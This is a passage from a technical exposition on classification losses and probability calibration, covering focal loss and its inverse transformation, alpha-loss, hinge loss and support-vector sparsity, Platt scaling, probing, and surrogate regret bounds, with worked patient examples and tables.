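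Squared loss with the logistic link is not convex in the score, which makes badly wrong scores hard to correct by gradient descent. For an ill patient with a score of −5, its slope is about −0.013, roughly 75 times smaller in magnitude than log loss's slope of about −0.99.

A nonconvex composite loss can still be strictly proper. For a group of patients with the same features, the risk falls until the score reaches ψ(η) and then rises, so it has only one minimum. But the model usually shares parameters across patients with different features, and a sum of functions with one minimum each can have several local minima. Training may then stop at one that isn't the global minimum, as it can with the sigmoid loss.

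### Focal loss

Neural networks usually end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, it is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. People often read these numbers as probabilities whatever the loss, which is a mistake for focal loss, a popular variant of log loss. For an ill patient given a probability q, focal loss is

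ℓ₁(q) = −(1 − q)^γ log q

and for a healthy one it is the same expression with q and 1 − q exchanged. The constant γ is zero or positive, and γ = 0 gives log loss. The extra factor reduces the loss on easy cases. With γ = 2, it multiplies the log loss by 0.01 if the true label has a probability of 0.9, but by 0.81 if the true label has a probability of 0.1. Lin and colleagues (not the Lin who wrote about margin losses) introduced it in 2017 for finding objects in images, where one class can vastly outnumber the other.

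Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is classification-calibrated for every γ but strictly proper only for γ = 0. With two classes and a positive γ, the best report is always closer to one half than the true probability is, except at 0, ½ and 1. Solving for the best report numerically gives:

| True probability η | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
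|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Every report in the table leads to the right label at a threshold of one half, but focal loss can lead to the wrong label at other thresholds. With γ = 2, a patient with a 2% chance of illness gets a report of about 0.19, so a doctor who uses a threshold of 0.1 would treat this patient even though the true chance of illness is far below the threshold.

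The true probability is recoverable because each report is best for only one η. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) shows that focal loss is strictly convex in the probability of the true label. (It is not convex in the score, since its curve bends downwards for very negative scores.) The conditional risk is then also strictly convex in q, so the report at which its slope is zero is the only minimizer. Setting that slope to zero and solving for η gives the transformation that Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose:

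η = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q))

h(q) = q / ((1 − q)^γ − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) q log q)

For γ = 2, the transformation turns a reported 0.69 back into about 0.90. It never changes which class has the highest probability, and it has no constants to fit. With more than two classes, it computes h for each class and divides each value by their sum. The error can then go in either direction, and with 1,000 classes focal loss can also make the highest probability too high.

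Focal loss on scores is strictly proper composite. Its correct inverse link applies the softmax and then the transformation, rather than the softmax alone.

### Why focal loss can look well calibrated

Networks trained with focal loss often have better frequency calibration on new data than networks trained with log loss. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, offer an explanation consistent with the theory. Networks trained with a proper loss tend to be well calibrated on their training data but overconfident on new data. Focal loss is a proper loss applied to transformed probabilities, so the transformed probabilities should also be overconfident on new data. The raw softmax outputs are less extreme than the transformed probabilities, which can offset this overconfidence.

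The correction for two classes resembles temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a trained network. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T, usually chosen on held-out data. AIhub's *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness* (2024), a summary by Komisarenko, reports that the focal correction always lies between two temperature scalings, with

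T = 1/(γ + 1) and T = 1/(γ + 1 − ½ log(γ + 1))

For γ = 2, these bounds multiply the score by 3 and by about 2.45. The correction multiplies the scores for the three groups in the table by about 2.7.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested their transformation on artificial three-class data with known true probabilities. They trained small networks with log loss and with focal loss at γ = 1 and γ = 5. All the networks had about the same error rate, but only log loss gave nearly correct probabilities directly. Temperature scaling brought the focal-loss estimates closer to the truth but left a large gap, whereas the transformation removed almost all of the gap.

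The results on real images were mixed. The researchers used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with networks of 8 to 110 layers, values of γ from 0 to 3, and ten runs per setting. The true probabilities for these images are unknown, so they measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and observed accuracy after sorting the predictions into ten bins.

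The transformation improved calibration on SVHN for networks of every size they tested. On CIFAR10 with ordinary training, it made the calibration of the 110-layer network worse. The best γ also varied with the network and the amount of data:

| Data | Network | Best γ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 layers | 0 |
| CIFAR10 | 20 layers | 1 |
| CIFAR10 | 110 layers | 2 |
| 10% of CIFAR10 | 110 layers | 3 |

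This pattern fits the idea that two errors cancel. Larger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overfitting and so to more overconfidence, which the underconfidence from a higher γ offsets. The transformation removes the underconfidence but leaves the overconfidence. When the researchers reduced overconfidence by training on slightly softened labels, a larger γ always made the raw outputs worse, and the transformation helped.

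The cancellation therefore doesn't justify trusting the softmax output of focal loss in general. In experiments on 30 datasets, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss was less well calibrated than log loss on most, and that the transformation made the two comparable. Someone who needs probabilities could use either log loss or focal loss with the transformation, and check the result on held-out data. Komisarenko and Kull combine the focal correction with temperature scaling and tune both on held-out data. According to AIhub, the combination clearly outperformed temperature scaling alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

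### Other improper losses with a link

*A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) notes that an improper loss can still lead to the true probability if the distortion it causes is known and invertible. Focal loss is one example. The earlier loss (y − q²)² is another, since squaring its best report recovers η.

Another example is α-loss, which Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021), in *Being Properly Improper*, extend and study. For positive α, its best report is

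η^α / (η^α + (1 − η)^α)

At α = 1, α-loss is log loss and the best report is η. As α goes to infinity, the loss approaches absolute loss and the best report goes to 0 or 1. At α = ½, the loss for an ill patient is (1 − q)/q, which is exponential loss with the score read through the logistic function, so the formula reproduces the distortion from the wrong link. For any finite positive α, dividing the logistic score by α and converting it back to a probability recovers η, so temperature scaling corrects the distortion exactly.

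Sypherd and colleagues use the distortion to correct for unreliable training labels. Suppose a random 10% of diagnoses are reversed. A group with a 90% chance of illness then appears to have an 82% chance, and minimizing a proper loss gives a report of 82%. With α = 1.45, the best report for these noisy labels is 90% again. Focal loss cannot make this correction because it moves reports towards one half, as the noise does.

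Choosing α is difficult. With the same 10% label error rate, a group with a 70% chance of illness needs α = 1.28, so no single value corrects both groups exactly. Sypherd and colleagues prove that when noise moves probabilities towards one half, some fixed α above 1 still does better than log loss. In their boosting experiments, α-loss also outperformed log loss on several kinds of corrupted data. This is a reason to use an improper loss deliberately, but doing so requires some knowledge of how the labels were corrupted.

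Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) look for links more systematically in *Calm Composite Losses*. They show that several losses in practical use are improper, so the normalized outputs of models trained with them are not valid probability estimates. They then prove that these losses are strictly proper composite with suitable links, using a sufficient condition they call calmness. They also derive a general formula for the inverse link. The formula is related to Bregman projections, which find the closest point in a set as measured by a Bregman divergence. In their simulations, the inverse link recovers class probabilities effectively.

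## Hinge loss: a classifier without probabilities

Focal loss and α-loss distort probabilities, but each has a formula that undoes the distortion. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yv), has no such formula. Support vector machines train on it, and for decades people have used them where they also wanted probabilities, so it matters what information the loss discards and what advantages it has.

### The best score, step by step

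For patients whose true probability of illness is η, the conditional risk of a score v is

η max(0, 1 − v) + (1 − η) max(0, 1 + v)

This function consists of three straight pieces:

| Score | Conditional risk | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | η(1 − v) | −η |
| from −1 to 1 | 1 − (2η − 1)v | 1 − 2η |
| above 1 | (1 − η)(1 + v) | 1 − η |

Unless η is exactly 0 or 1, the risk falls until v reaches −1 and rises after v passes 1, so the best score lies in the range from −1 to 1, inclusive. If η is above one half, the risk keeps falling until v = 1, so 1 is best. If η is below one half, the risk rises from v = −1 onwards, so −1 is best.

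For η = 0.51, the middle slope is −0.02 and the minimum is 0.98. For η = 0.99, the slope is −0.98, which is 49 times as steep, and the minimum is 0.02. Both minima are at v = 1. For η above 1/2, the size of η changes how much the expected loss falls as the score moves to 1, but not which score minimizes it.

The same thing happened with absolute loss, and the two losses are equivalent for scores between −1 and 1. Let q = (1 + v)/2, which ranges from 0 to 1, and write the label y as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The hinge loss is 1 − v = 2(1 − q) for an ill patient and 1 + v = 2q for a healthy one, so in both cases it is twice the absolute loss |y − q|. The best score of 1 therefore corresponds to the report of 100% that minimized absolute loss for the group of whom 70% are ill.

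### Approaching the hinge through smooth losses

One might suspect that the corner at v = 1 is a technicality and that rounding it off would bring the probabilities back. In a sense it does. Reid and Williamson consider the family

φ(v) = log(1 + exp(α(1 − v)))/α

Each member with a finite, positive α is smooth, convex and strictly proper composite. With g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−αt)), the slope of φ at v is −g(1 − v), and the formula for the inverse link gives

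q(v) = g(1 + v) / (g(1 + v) + g(1 − v))

The probability that belongs to a score depends heavily on α:

| Score v | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

*Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) studies the same loss with 1/α as a "temperature" and shows that it is never below the hinge loss and never more than (log 2)/α above it. At α = 10, the loss is therefore within 0.07 of the hinge everywhere, yet it determines η exactly, while the hinge determines only whether η is above or below one half.

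In practice the difference is less dramatic, because the smooth loss packs the information into a shrinking range of scores. For large α and η above one half, the best score is approximately

1 + (1/α) log((2η − 1)/(1 − η))

At α = 10 this gives 0.68 for η = 0.51 and 1.46 for η = 0.99. At α = 100 the scores are 0.97 and 1.05, and at α = 1,000 they are 0.997 and 1.005. As α grows, a model therefore has to match its best score more precisely for the probability to be recoverable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' lower bound on the regret also shrinks as α grows. For an error of 0.1 in the probability, the bound is only 0.02/α.

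The hinge loss is the limit of this family as α goes to infinity. In the limit, the inverse link gives 1/2 for every score strictly between −1 and 1, 0 for scores below −1, 1 for scores above 1, and 2/3 for a score of exactly 1. The 2/3 comes from how this family rounds the hinge's corner, with a slope of −1/2 at v = 1, and not from anything about patients. A different rounding could have any slope from −1 to 0 there, so the link formula could return any probability from 1/2 to 1, which is the range of η for which a score of 1 is optimal.

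(Reid and Williamson's preprint prints the limit as α → 0 and concludes that all probability estimates end up just beside one half. They do when α goes to 0, but the loss is then, apart from a growing constant, a straight line with slope −1/2, and no longer resembles the hinge. In the correct limit, it is the best scores for all η above one half that pile up, at 1.)

### What the hinge loss gives in return

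A support vector machine usually works with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. It chooses the score function f that minimizes

λ‖f‖² + average of φ(yf(x)) over the training cases

where ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is and λ sets the price of complication. The solution scores a new patient by adding up the patient's similarity to each training case, multiplied by a coefficient for that case. The size of the coefficient is proportional to the steepness of the loss at the case's margin. The hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, so every training case that the machine classifies with more than that margin gets a coefficient of zero, and one could delete it without changing the solution. The cases that remain are the support vectors. The fewer there are, the faster the machine scores a new patient.

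Logistic and exponential loss are never flat, so under them every case keeps a coefficient.

An example with 100 patients shows how many cases drop out under the hinge loss. The patients have nearly the same features, 70 of them are ill, and the machine has given them all scores close to the best score of 1. The 30 healthy patients have margins near −1, where the loss is steep, so all of them are support vectors, and each pulls the score down with the same force. The score can stay near 1 only if about 30 ill patients, those with margins slightly below 1, pull it up with equal force. The other 40 ill patients have margins slightly above 1 and drop out. That leaves about 60 support vectors, twice the number of patients whom even the best classifier gets wrong.

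This is only a sketch, but Steinwart proved the result it suggests. For hinge loss and a suitable kernel, the share of training cases that become support vectors tends to the population average of 2 min(η, 1 − η), which is twice the lowest achievable error rate. For squared hinge loss, Steinwart found that the share tends to the probability that η is strictly between 0 and 1. Every case with an uncertain label becomes a support vector because the best score, 2η − 1, gives it a margin below 1, on the sloping part of the loss.

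If η is 0.1 or 0.9 for every patient, the hinge loss keeps 20% of the cases as support vectors and the squared hinge keeps all of them. However, we can recover η for every patient only with the squared hinge. In *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, Bartlett and Tewari (2007) asked whether another loss might keep most of the hinge's sparseness and still let us estimate most values of η.

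One of their examples is a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge. The link formula gives q = (2 + v)/4 for scores between −1 and 1, so a score of −1 corresponds to 1/4 and a score of 1 to 3/4. Patients with a 60% chance of illness get a best score of 0.4, and those with a 70% chance get 0.8, but those with an 80% or 90% chance both get 1. The mixture recovers probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, but it can't distinguish among those above 3/4 or among those below 1/4.

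The shares of support vectors are as follows:

| Loss | η = 0.1 or 0.9 | η = 0.4 or 0.6 | Recovers η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 20% | 80% | nowhere |
| One third squared hinge, two thirds hinge | 40% | 100% | between 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Squared hinge | 100% | 100% | everywhere |

Inside the interval where the mixture recovers η, every case is a support vector. Outside it, the share of support vectors falls linearly to zero as η goes to 0 or 1, but from a higher level than under the pure hinge loss.

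Bartlett and Tewari's limit theorem covers losses that are convex and smooth up to some positive margin, have a corner there, and are flat beyond it. The features must lie in a closed ball and have a probability density. The kernel must be bounded, analytic (smooth in a strong sense) and rich enough to approximate any continuous function, and λ must go to zero slowly enough as the data grow. The theorem also excludes populations in which one constant score is optimal for everyone, such as one where η is 0.9 for every patient.

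Their negative result requires weaker assumptions. It applies to any classification-calibrated convex margin loss that becomes flat at a finite margin and has finitely many kinks before it. If the best score for some η is not a best score for any other, the loss gives no sparseness at that η or anywhere between η and 1 − η. (A loss without a flat part gives no sparseness at all.) A modeller who wants to distinguish a 10% chance of illness from nearby probabilities therefore gives up sparseness for every patient whose chance of illness is between 10% and 90%. Giving up the probabilities around one half, which the doctor with a threshold of 0.1 might not need, does not restore sparseness. The modeller can regain it only by shrinking the interval from its ends.

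Bartlett and Tewari suggest that estimating probabilities within an interval such as 5% to 95% might be enough for many purposes. In the same family of mixtures, that takes about 82% squared hinge. One in five patients with a 1% chance of illness would then become a support vector, compared with one in fifty under the pure hinge loss. Every patient with a chance between 5% and 95% would be a support vector.

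Sparsity also saves less than one might expect, because the share of training cases that become support vectors settles at a constant, so their number grows in proportion to the data. If the best possible error rate is 10%, a million training cases leave about 200,000 support vectors. If it is 40%, they leave about 800,000. The solution is sparsest when the two classes are easy to tell apart, in which case most class probabilities are close to 0 or 1 anyway.

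### Fitting a curve to the scores

Platt (1999) wanted to keep the sparse machine and still get probabilities. A kernel classifier trained on log loss would provide them directly, but with a coefficient for every case. Platt instead trained an ordinary support vector machine first and then converted its scores with

q = 1/(1 + exp(Av + B))

The constants A and B minimize log loss, which is strictly proper, but they are fitted only after the machine has reduced each patient's features to a single score. On three data sets, Platt found that the resulting probabilities were about as good as those from the kernel method trained on log loss.

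The fitting step replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives these as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive cases and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative cases, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. With 70 ill patients and 30 healthy ones, the targets are 0.986 and 0.031. If the labels stayed at 1 and 0, scores that separated the two groups perfectly would make the best curve infinitely steep.

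Platt's published pseudocode computed the objective using the last case's target instead of each case's own, replaced the logarithm of zero with −200, and used an update rule that is not guaranteed to converge. Lin, Lin and Weng proved that the fitting problem is convex and wrote a version that always reaches the minimum. They compared it with Platt's algorithm, after fixing the bug in the objective, on 110 fitting problems from each of two data sets. On the sonar data, both reached an objective of 107.78. On the shuttle data, Platt's algorithm averaged 589 overflow errors and stopped at 158.62, while theirs had none and reached 157.83. Their code went into LIBSVM, a software library for support vector machines.

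However carefully the curve is fitted, the theory of the previous pages still applies. If the machine reached the minimum of its expected loss, all scores would be 1 or −1, and a curve through them could give only two different probabilities. Suppose that half the patients in a group have a 2% chance of illness and the other half have a 20% chance. All of them would score −1, and the best curve would assign 11% to everyone. This is the right frequency for the group, but the doctor with a threshold of 0.1 would treat them all, including the half with a 2% chance, who are better left alone. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls this kind of damage grouping loss, which is the gap between the information one could observe and the information that the calibration step uses.

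Platt's method works as well as it does because real machines stay away from that minimum. Part of the reason is the penalty λ‖f‖². In the simplest possible case, a single group of patients with its own score v and a penalty of λv², the best score for η above one half is the smaller of 1 and

(2η − 1)/(2λ)

With λ = 0.25, groups with a 60%, 70% and 90% chance of illness score 0.4, 0.8 and 1, so the scores rise with η, at least up to 75%. With λ = 0.05, all three groups score 1. The penalty can make the score vary with the probability, but the theory showing that the machine classifies well requires the penalty to vanish as data accumulate. A model that is too simple to reach the best scores, such as a linear one, can also produce scores that vary with the probability. How well such scores rank the patients depends on the data and the kernel, and no theorem about the hinge loss guarantees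 a good ranking.

Platt's method also assumes that the curve is S-shaped, and *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* reports that it works best when the distortion in the scores has that shape. The usual alternative, isotonic regression, fits whatever non-decreasing curve suits the data, but it overfits when data are scarce. Both methods keep patients in the order of their scores, although isotonic regression may tie some of them, and neither can separate two patients with the same score.

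### Bracketing the probability with many classifiers

A different repair accepts that a hinge classifier gives only a label and asks for many labels. As with the doctor whose threshold was 0.1, a weight of 1 − c for ill patients and c for healthy ones moves the boundary to c. Wang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Multiclass Probability Estimation With Support Vector Machines*, outline the general proof: between −1 and 1 the conditional risk has slope c − η, so the best score is 1 if η is above c and −1 if η is below it. (Their lemma prints the best score as η − c, but its proof ends correctly with the sign of η − c. If the lemma were right as printed, one classifier would be enough to recover η.)

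We can estimate η by training nine machines, with c = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the first six label a patient "ill" and the last three label the patient "healthy", then η should lie between 0.6 and 0.7, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.65. *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners* (Langford and Zadrozny, 2005) proposed a reduction of this kind, called probing. *Probability estimation for large-margin classifiers* (Wang, Shen and Liu, 2008) developed the method for support vector machines and related classifiers. Reid and Williamson prove that calibration at every threshold amounts to strict properness, and they present this theorem as the intuition behind probing.

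Bracketing needs only the signs of the scores, unlike Platt's curve. It fits a new machine to the features for each threshold, so it can distinguish patients whom a single machine would score alike. Tasche finds that probing reduces the loss of information.

The grid limits the precision of the estimates. With nine machines, even perfect labels can leave an error of 0.05, and patients with a 1% chance and a 9% chance of illness both get an estimate of 5%. For a rare disease, the modeller would have to add thresholds near zero, where the few ill patients get nearly all the weight. For the estimates to converge to the true probabilities, the largest gap in the grid and the penalty λ must both go to zero while the number of training cases goes to infinity (Zeng and Zhang, 2022, *Linear Algorithms for Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation*).

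With finite data, the labels may also be inconsistent. For the population, a patient who is "healthy" at one threshold is "healthy" at every higher one. Machines trained separately can violate this, and might label a patient "ill" up to 0.4, "healthy" at 0.5, "ill" at 0.6 and "healthy" from 0.7. The usual estimate averages the lowest threshold labeled "healthy" and the highest labeled "ill", which here gives 0.55. This is a reasonable compromise, but the width of a grid cell no longer measures the estimate's uncertainty.

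Using nine thresholds requires training and storing nine machines for each value of λ tried, which offsets some of the benefit of sparseness. More classes require more machines. Wang, Zhang and Wu estimate a probability for each pair of classes, which for ten classes requires 45 sets of machines. Zeng and Zhang compare every class with one common baseline class and need only nine sets, though they got their most accurate estimates from a slower scheme that sets each class against all the others.

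If a doctor's threshold is fixed at c = 0.1, a single machine trained with the weights for that threshold gives the treatment decision directly. Bracketing is worthwhile only if the thresholds vary or are unknown. Whether such a decision is easier to learn than a probability is a separate question.

### How the repairs compare

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the repairs on two artificial problems that Wang, Shen and Liu had used. In the first, the points lie in a disk, the label depends on which half they are in, and a random 20% of the labels are flipped. In the second, the two classes follow mirror-image wavy curves that overlap in one region. Each run used 100 training cases and 900 test cases, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

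They added two methods. One converts the scores of an ordinary support vector machine to probabilities with the inverse link of the smooth loss, choosing α to minimize log loss on the training data. The other trains on the smooth loss itself, with α = 1. They also included an older proposal by Sollich, which treats the negative of the hinge loss for each class as a log probability and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. This method converts a score of 1 to a probability of 88%, whatever the data.

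| Method | Log loss, disk | Log loss, curves | Error rate, disk | Error rate, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.579 | 0.138 | 25.8% | 7.5% |
| Hinge, Platt's curve | 0.582 | 0.163 | 23.4% | 7.7% |
| Hinge, Sollich's rule | 0.566 | 0.155 | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| Hinge, bracketing | 0.566 | 0.153 | 21.7% | 6.9% |
| Hinge, smooth link | 0.558 | 0.142 | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| Smooth loss throughout | 0.549 | 0.134 | 21.4% | 6.1% |

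(The paper describes its measure as a divergence from the true probabilities. But on the disk a divergence of 0.55 would be far worse than that of someone who always says one half, so the figures must be average log losses, with a floor of 0.500.)

Platt's curve has the highest log loss on both problems. Much of the gap reflects the tuning, since a tuned version scored 0.569 and 0.153, matching bracketing on the curves and nearly matching it on the disk. Platt's curve also changed some labels, because its constant B lets the probability cross one half at a score other than zero. On the disk, the error rate rose to 23.4%, from 21.9% for the same kind of machine when labels were assigned by the sign of its score. The smooth link and Sollich's rule cannot change labels this way because both assign a probability of one half to a score of zero.

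The disk is an easy test of the repairs. Every true probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, so a method that always picked the more likely label and gave it 80% would reach the floor. Scores of only 1 and −1 would lose no information about these probabilities, and the results cannot show whether a method distinguishes a 60% chance from a 90% one. The curves produce intermediate probabilities only where the two classes overlap. The comparison is also uneven, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues copied the figures for logistic regression, the tuned version of Platt's method and bracketing from the earlier study. The logistic regression figures average only the 66 runs that did not break down.

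Training on the smooth loss throughout gave the lowest log loss and the lowest error rate on both problems. The smooth loss has no flat part, so its solutions are not sparse, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the coefficients to set some of them to zero. Because such a penalty provides the sparseness, the modeller can choose a loss whose solutions still give probability estimates.

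## How loss regret bounds classification error

Minimizing any classification-calibrated loss over a whole population leads to the best classifier. In practice, training stops short of the minimum and leaves some surrogate regret r, so it matters how large the classification regret can still be. (Classification regret is the error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.)

The bound from the earlier proof, ε + r/δ, is loose. For squared hinge loss and r = 0.01, even the best choice of ε gives a bound of 0.41. Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound of 0.10 and show that no smaller bound holds for every population.

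### The ψ-transform

If a patient's true probability is η, a wrong label has a regret of θ = |2η − 1|. Any score that leads to the wrong label has a surrogate regret of at least H⁻(η) − H(η). The ψ-transform expresses this gap in terms of θ:

ψ(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2)

For a convex calibrated loss, H⁻ always equals φ(0), so

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

This function is convex because H is concave. For a nonconvex loss the gap need not be convex, and Bartlett and colleagues then take ψ to be the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Their theorem is

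ψ(classification regret) ≤ surrogate regret

The proof has three steps:

1. The classification regret is an average over all patients, in which a mislabeled patient counts as |2η − 1| and everyone else as 0.
2. Because ψ is convex, ψ of this average is at most the average of the ψ values (Jensen's inequality).
3. Since ψ(0) = 0, correctly labeled patients add nothing to the average of the ψ values. A mislabeled patient adds ψ(|2η − 1|), which is at most the gap and therefore at most that patient's surrogate regret.

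For a convex loss, the bound cannot be improved, because it holds with equality for some populations. Suppose every patient has η = (1 + θ)/2 and a score of 0, and the classifier labels a score of 0 "healthy". Then the classification regret is θ and the surrogate regret is ψ(θ).

With a nonconvex loss, the worst population may have to contain two kinds of patient. In one of Bartlett and colleagues' examples, the gap is 4/3 at θ = 1/3 and 3 at θ = 1. If everyone has θ = 1/3 and the wrong label, the classification regret is 1/3 and the surrogate regret is at least 4/3. If instead a third of the patients are certainly ill and mislabeled, and η is one half for the rest, the classification regret is still 1/3 but the surrogate regret can be as low as 1, so the definition needs the convex lower bound of the gap.

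### Four losses compared

Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 turns the minimum conditional risk into 1 − θ for hinge loss, 1 − θ² for squared hinge loss and √(1 − θ²) for exponential loss. All three have φ(0) = 1, so subtracting these from 1 gives ψ. For logistic loss, φ(0) is log 2, and subtracting the entropy gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)]

which is close to θ²/2 when θ is small. Solving ψ(θ) = r gives the largest classification regret that is possible for each surrogate regret r:

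| Loss | ψ(θ) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared hinge | θ² | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Logistic | as above | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The bound shrinks linearly with the regret for the hinge loss, but roughly with the square root of the regret for the other losses. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore requires reducing the hinge regret by a factor of 10, but the regret of the other losses by a factor of about 100. An earlier theorem by Zhang gives a bound of √(2r) for the exponential and logistic losses, which is almost as sharp (0.1414 at r = 0.01, compared with 0.141).

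The numbers within a column are not directly comparable, because the losses have different scales. Measuring logistic loss with base-2 logarithms changes its bound at r = 0.01 from 0.14 to 0.12 without changing the classifier. Multiplying the hinge loss by 10 changes its bound from 0.01 to 0.001. A regret of 0.01 is also harder to reach under some losses than others. Rescaling a loss does not change its rate, however, so linear and square-root rates can still be compared.

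### Why strictly proper losses have weaker bounds

The weight function shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a patient's true probability is η = ½ + d. Under a proper loss, the cheapest report on the wrong side of one half is one half itself, and its regret is

∫ (½ + d − c) w(c) dc, over thresholds c from ½ to ½ + d

For squared loss, w is 2 everywhere and the integral is d². It is quadratic in d because the range of thresholds has width d and each threshold in it contributes a regret of at most 2d. The classification regret of the wrong label is 2d, which shrinks only in proportion to d, because zero-one loss has all its weight concentrated at the single threshold one half.

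A strictly proper loss cannot put all its weight at one half, because it must also penalize errors at other thresholds, so part of its regret comes from probability errors that change no label. Under squared loss, reporting 0.8 for a patient whose true probability is 0.9 has a regret of 0.01, and so does reporting 0.5 for a patient whose true probability is 0.6. The first patient still gets the right label, but the second is on the boundary and may get the wrong one. If we know only that the regret is 0.01, we have to allow for all of it coming from patients like the second.

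The strictly proper loss with weight function w(c) = (c − ½)² is an extreme case, because stating one half when η is ½ + d has a regret of only d⁴/12. In terms of θ = 2d this is θ⁴/192, so a surrogate regret of 0.01 guarantees nothing at all about the error rate. Part of the trouble is scale, but not all of it. If we multiply the loss by 24 to match the total weight of squared loss and zero-one loss, a regret of 0.01 allows a classification regret of up to 0.53. For squared loss the figure is 0.20, and for zero-one loss it is 0.01. (Squared hinge loss had 0.10 because it is four times squared loss on the probability scale.)

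### When few cases lie near one half

The worst populations for the square-root losses consist of patients whose probabilities are close to one half, because labeling these patients wrongly adds little surrogate regret. The bound improves if a population has few such patients.

Suppose no patient has a true probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Every wrong label then has a θ of at least 0.4. Under squared hinge loss, its surrogate regret is at least θ², which is at least 0.4θ. The classification regret is therefore at most r/0.4, or 2.5r, a bound that is linear in r. At r = 0.01, the bound falls from 0.10 to 0.025. The same argument gives a bound of about 0.05 for the exponential and logistic losses.

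Most populations are less clear-cut. Mammen and Tsybakov proposed a condition in 1999 that covers the cases in between: the share of patients whose η is within ε of one half, but not equal to it, is at most a constant times ε^β. A larger β means fewer doubtful cases, and β = 0 allows any population. From this condition, Bartlett and colleagues derive a sharper bound. For losses whose ψ behaves like θ², it limits the classification regret to a constant times

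r^((1 + β)/(2 + β))

The exponent rises from ½ at β = 0 towards 1 as β grows. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, β is 1 and the exponent is 2/3. The worst classifier for a given r then mislabels the patients closest to one half and no others. For squared hinge loss the bounds are:

| Population | Exponent of r | r = 0.01 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
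| η spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 0.048 | 0.0022 |
| No η between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |

The modeller doesn't need to know β to benefit, because the training procedure stays the same. The hinge loss's exponent is already 1, so it doesn't improve. On data with few doubtful cases, the hinge loss therefore has a much smaller advantage over the smooth losses than in the worst case.

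### From regret to errors in probability

Someone who wants probabilities needs a different bound, one that limits the error |q − η| for a given regret. In *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, Bao and Takatsu (2025) study such bounds for any number of outcomes. They prove that a proper loss has a bound that forces the error to zero whenever the regret goes to zero if and only if the loss is strictly proper.

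With two outcomes, the proof compares the height of H at the midpoint between η and q with the average of H(η) and H(q). The difference is never negative, because H is concave. The tangent at q is on or above the curve at the midpoint, and its height there is the average of H(q) and L(η, q). Subtracting gives

H((η + q)/2) − ½(H(η) + H(q)) ≤ ½(L(η, q) − H(η))

The right-hand side is half the regret. If the loss is strictly proper, H has no straight stretches, so the left-hand side cannot approach zero unless q approaches η. If the loss is proper but not strictly proper, H has a straight stretch, and a forecaster can make errors within it without incurring regret.

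Their second theorem shows that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, the error bound cannot shrink faster than the square root of the regret. The class includes every strongly proper loss, meaning one whose regret is at least a constant times the squared error, as well as other losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition. For squared loss, the error equals the square root of the regret, so a regret of 0.01 means an error of 0.1.

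With two outcomes, the limit follows from the concavity of H. The regret can grow in proportion to the error around some value of η only if H has a kink there. But a concave curve has finite curvature at almost every point, and at those points the regret of a small error grows only with its square. The rate can be slower. For w(c) = (c − ½)², the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the regret. Squared loss and log loss are both strongly proper, so they achieve the square-root rate, and no other loss in the class has a better one.

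However, a single kink at one half is enough to improve the rate for labels. One of Bao and Takatsu's examples is, in effect, squared loss plus a penalty of 1/3 for a wrong label. This loss is strictly proper, and its regret r is the squared-loss regret plus a third of the classification regret. The classification regret is therefore at most 3r, so a strictly proper loss can have a linear rate for labels, although the error in probability can still be as large as √r. But the loss jumps at one half, so gradient descent cannot use the penalty.

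### Smooth losses and the linear rate

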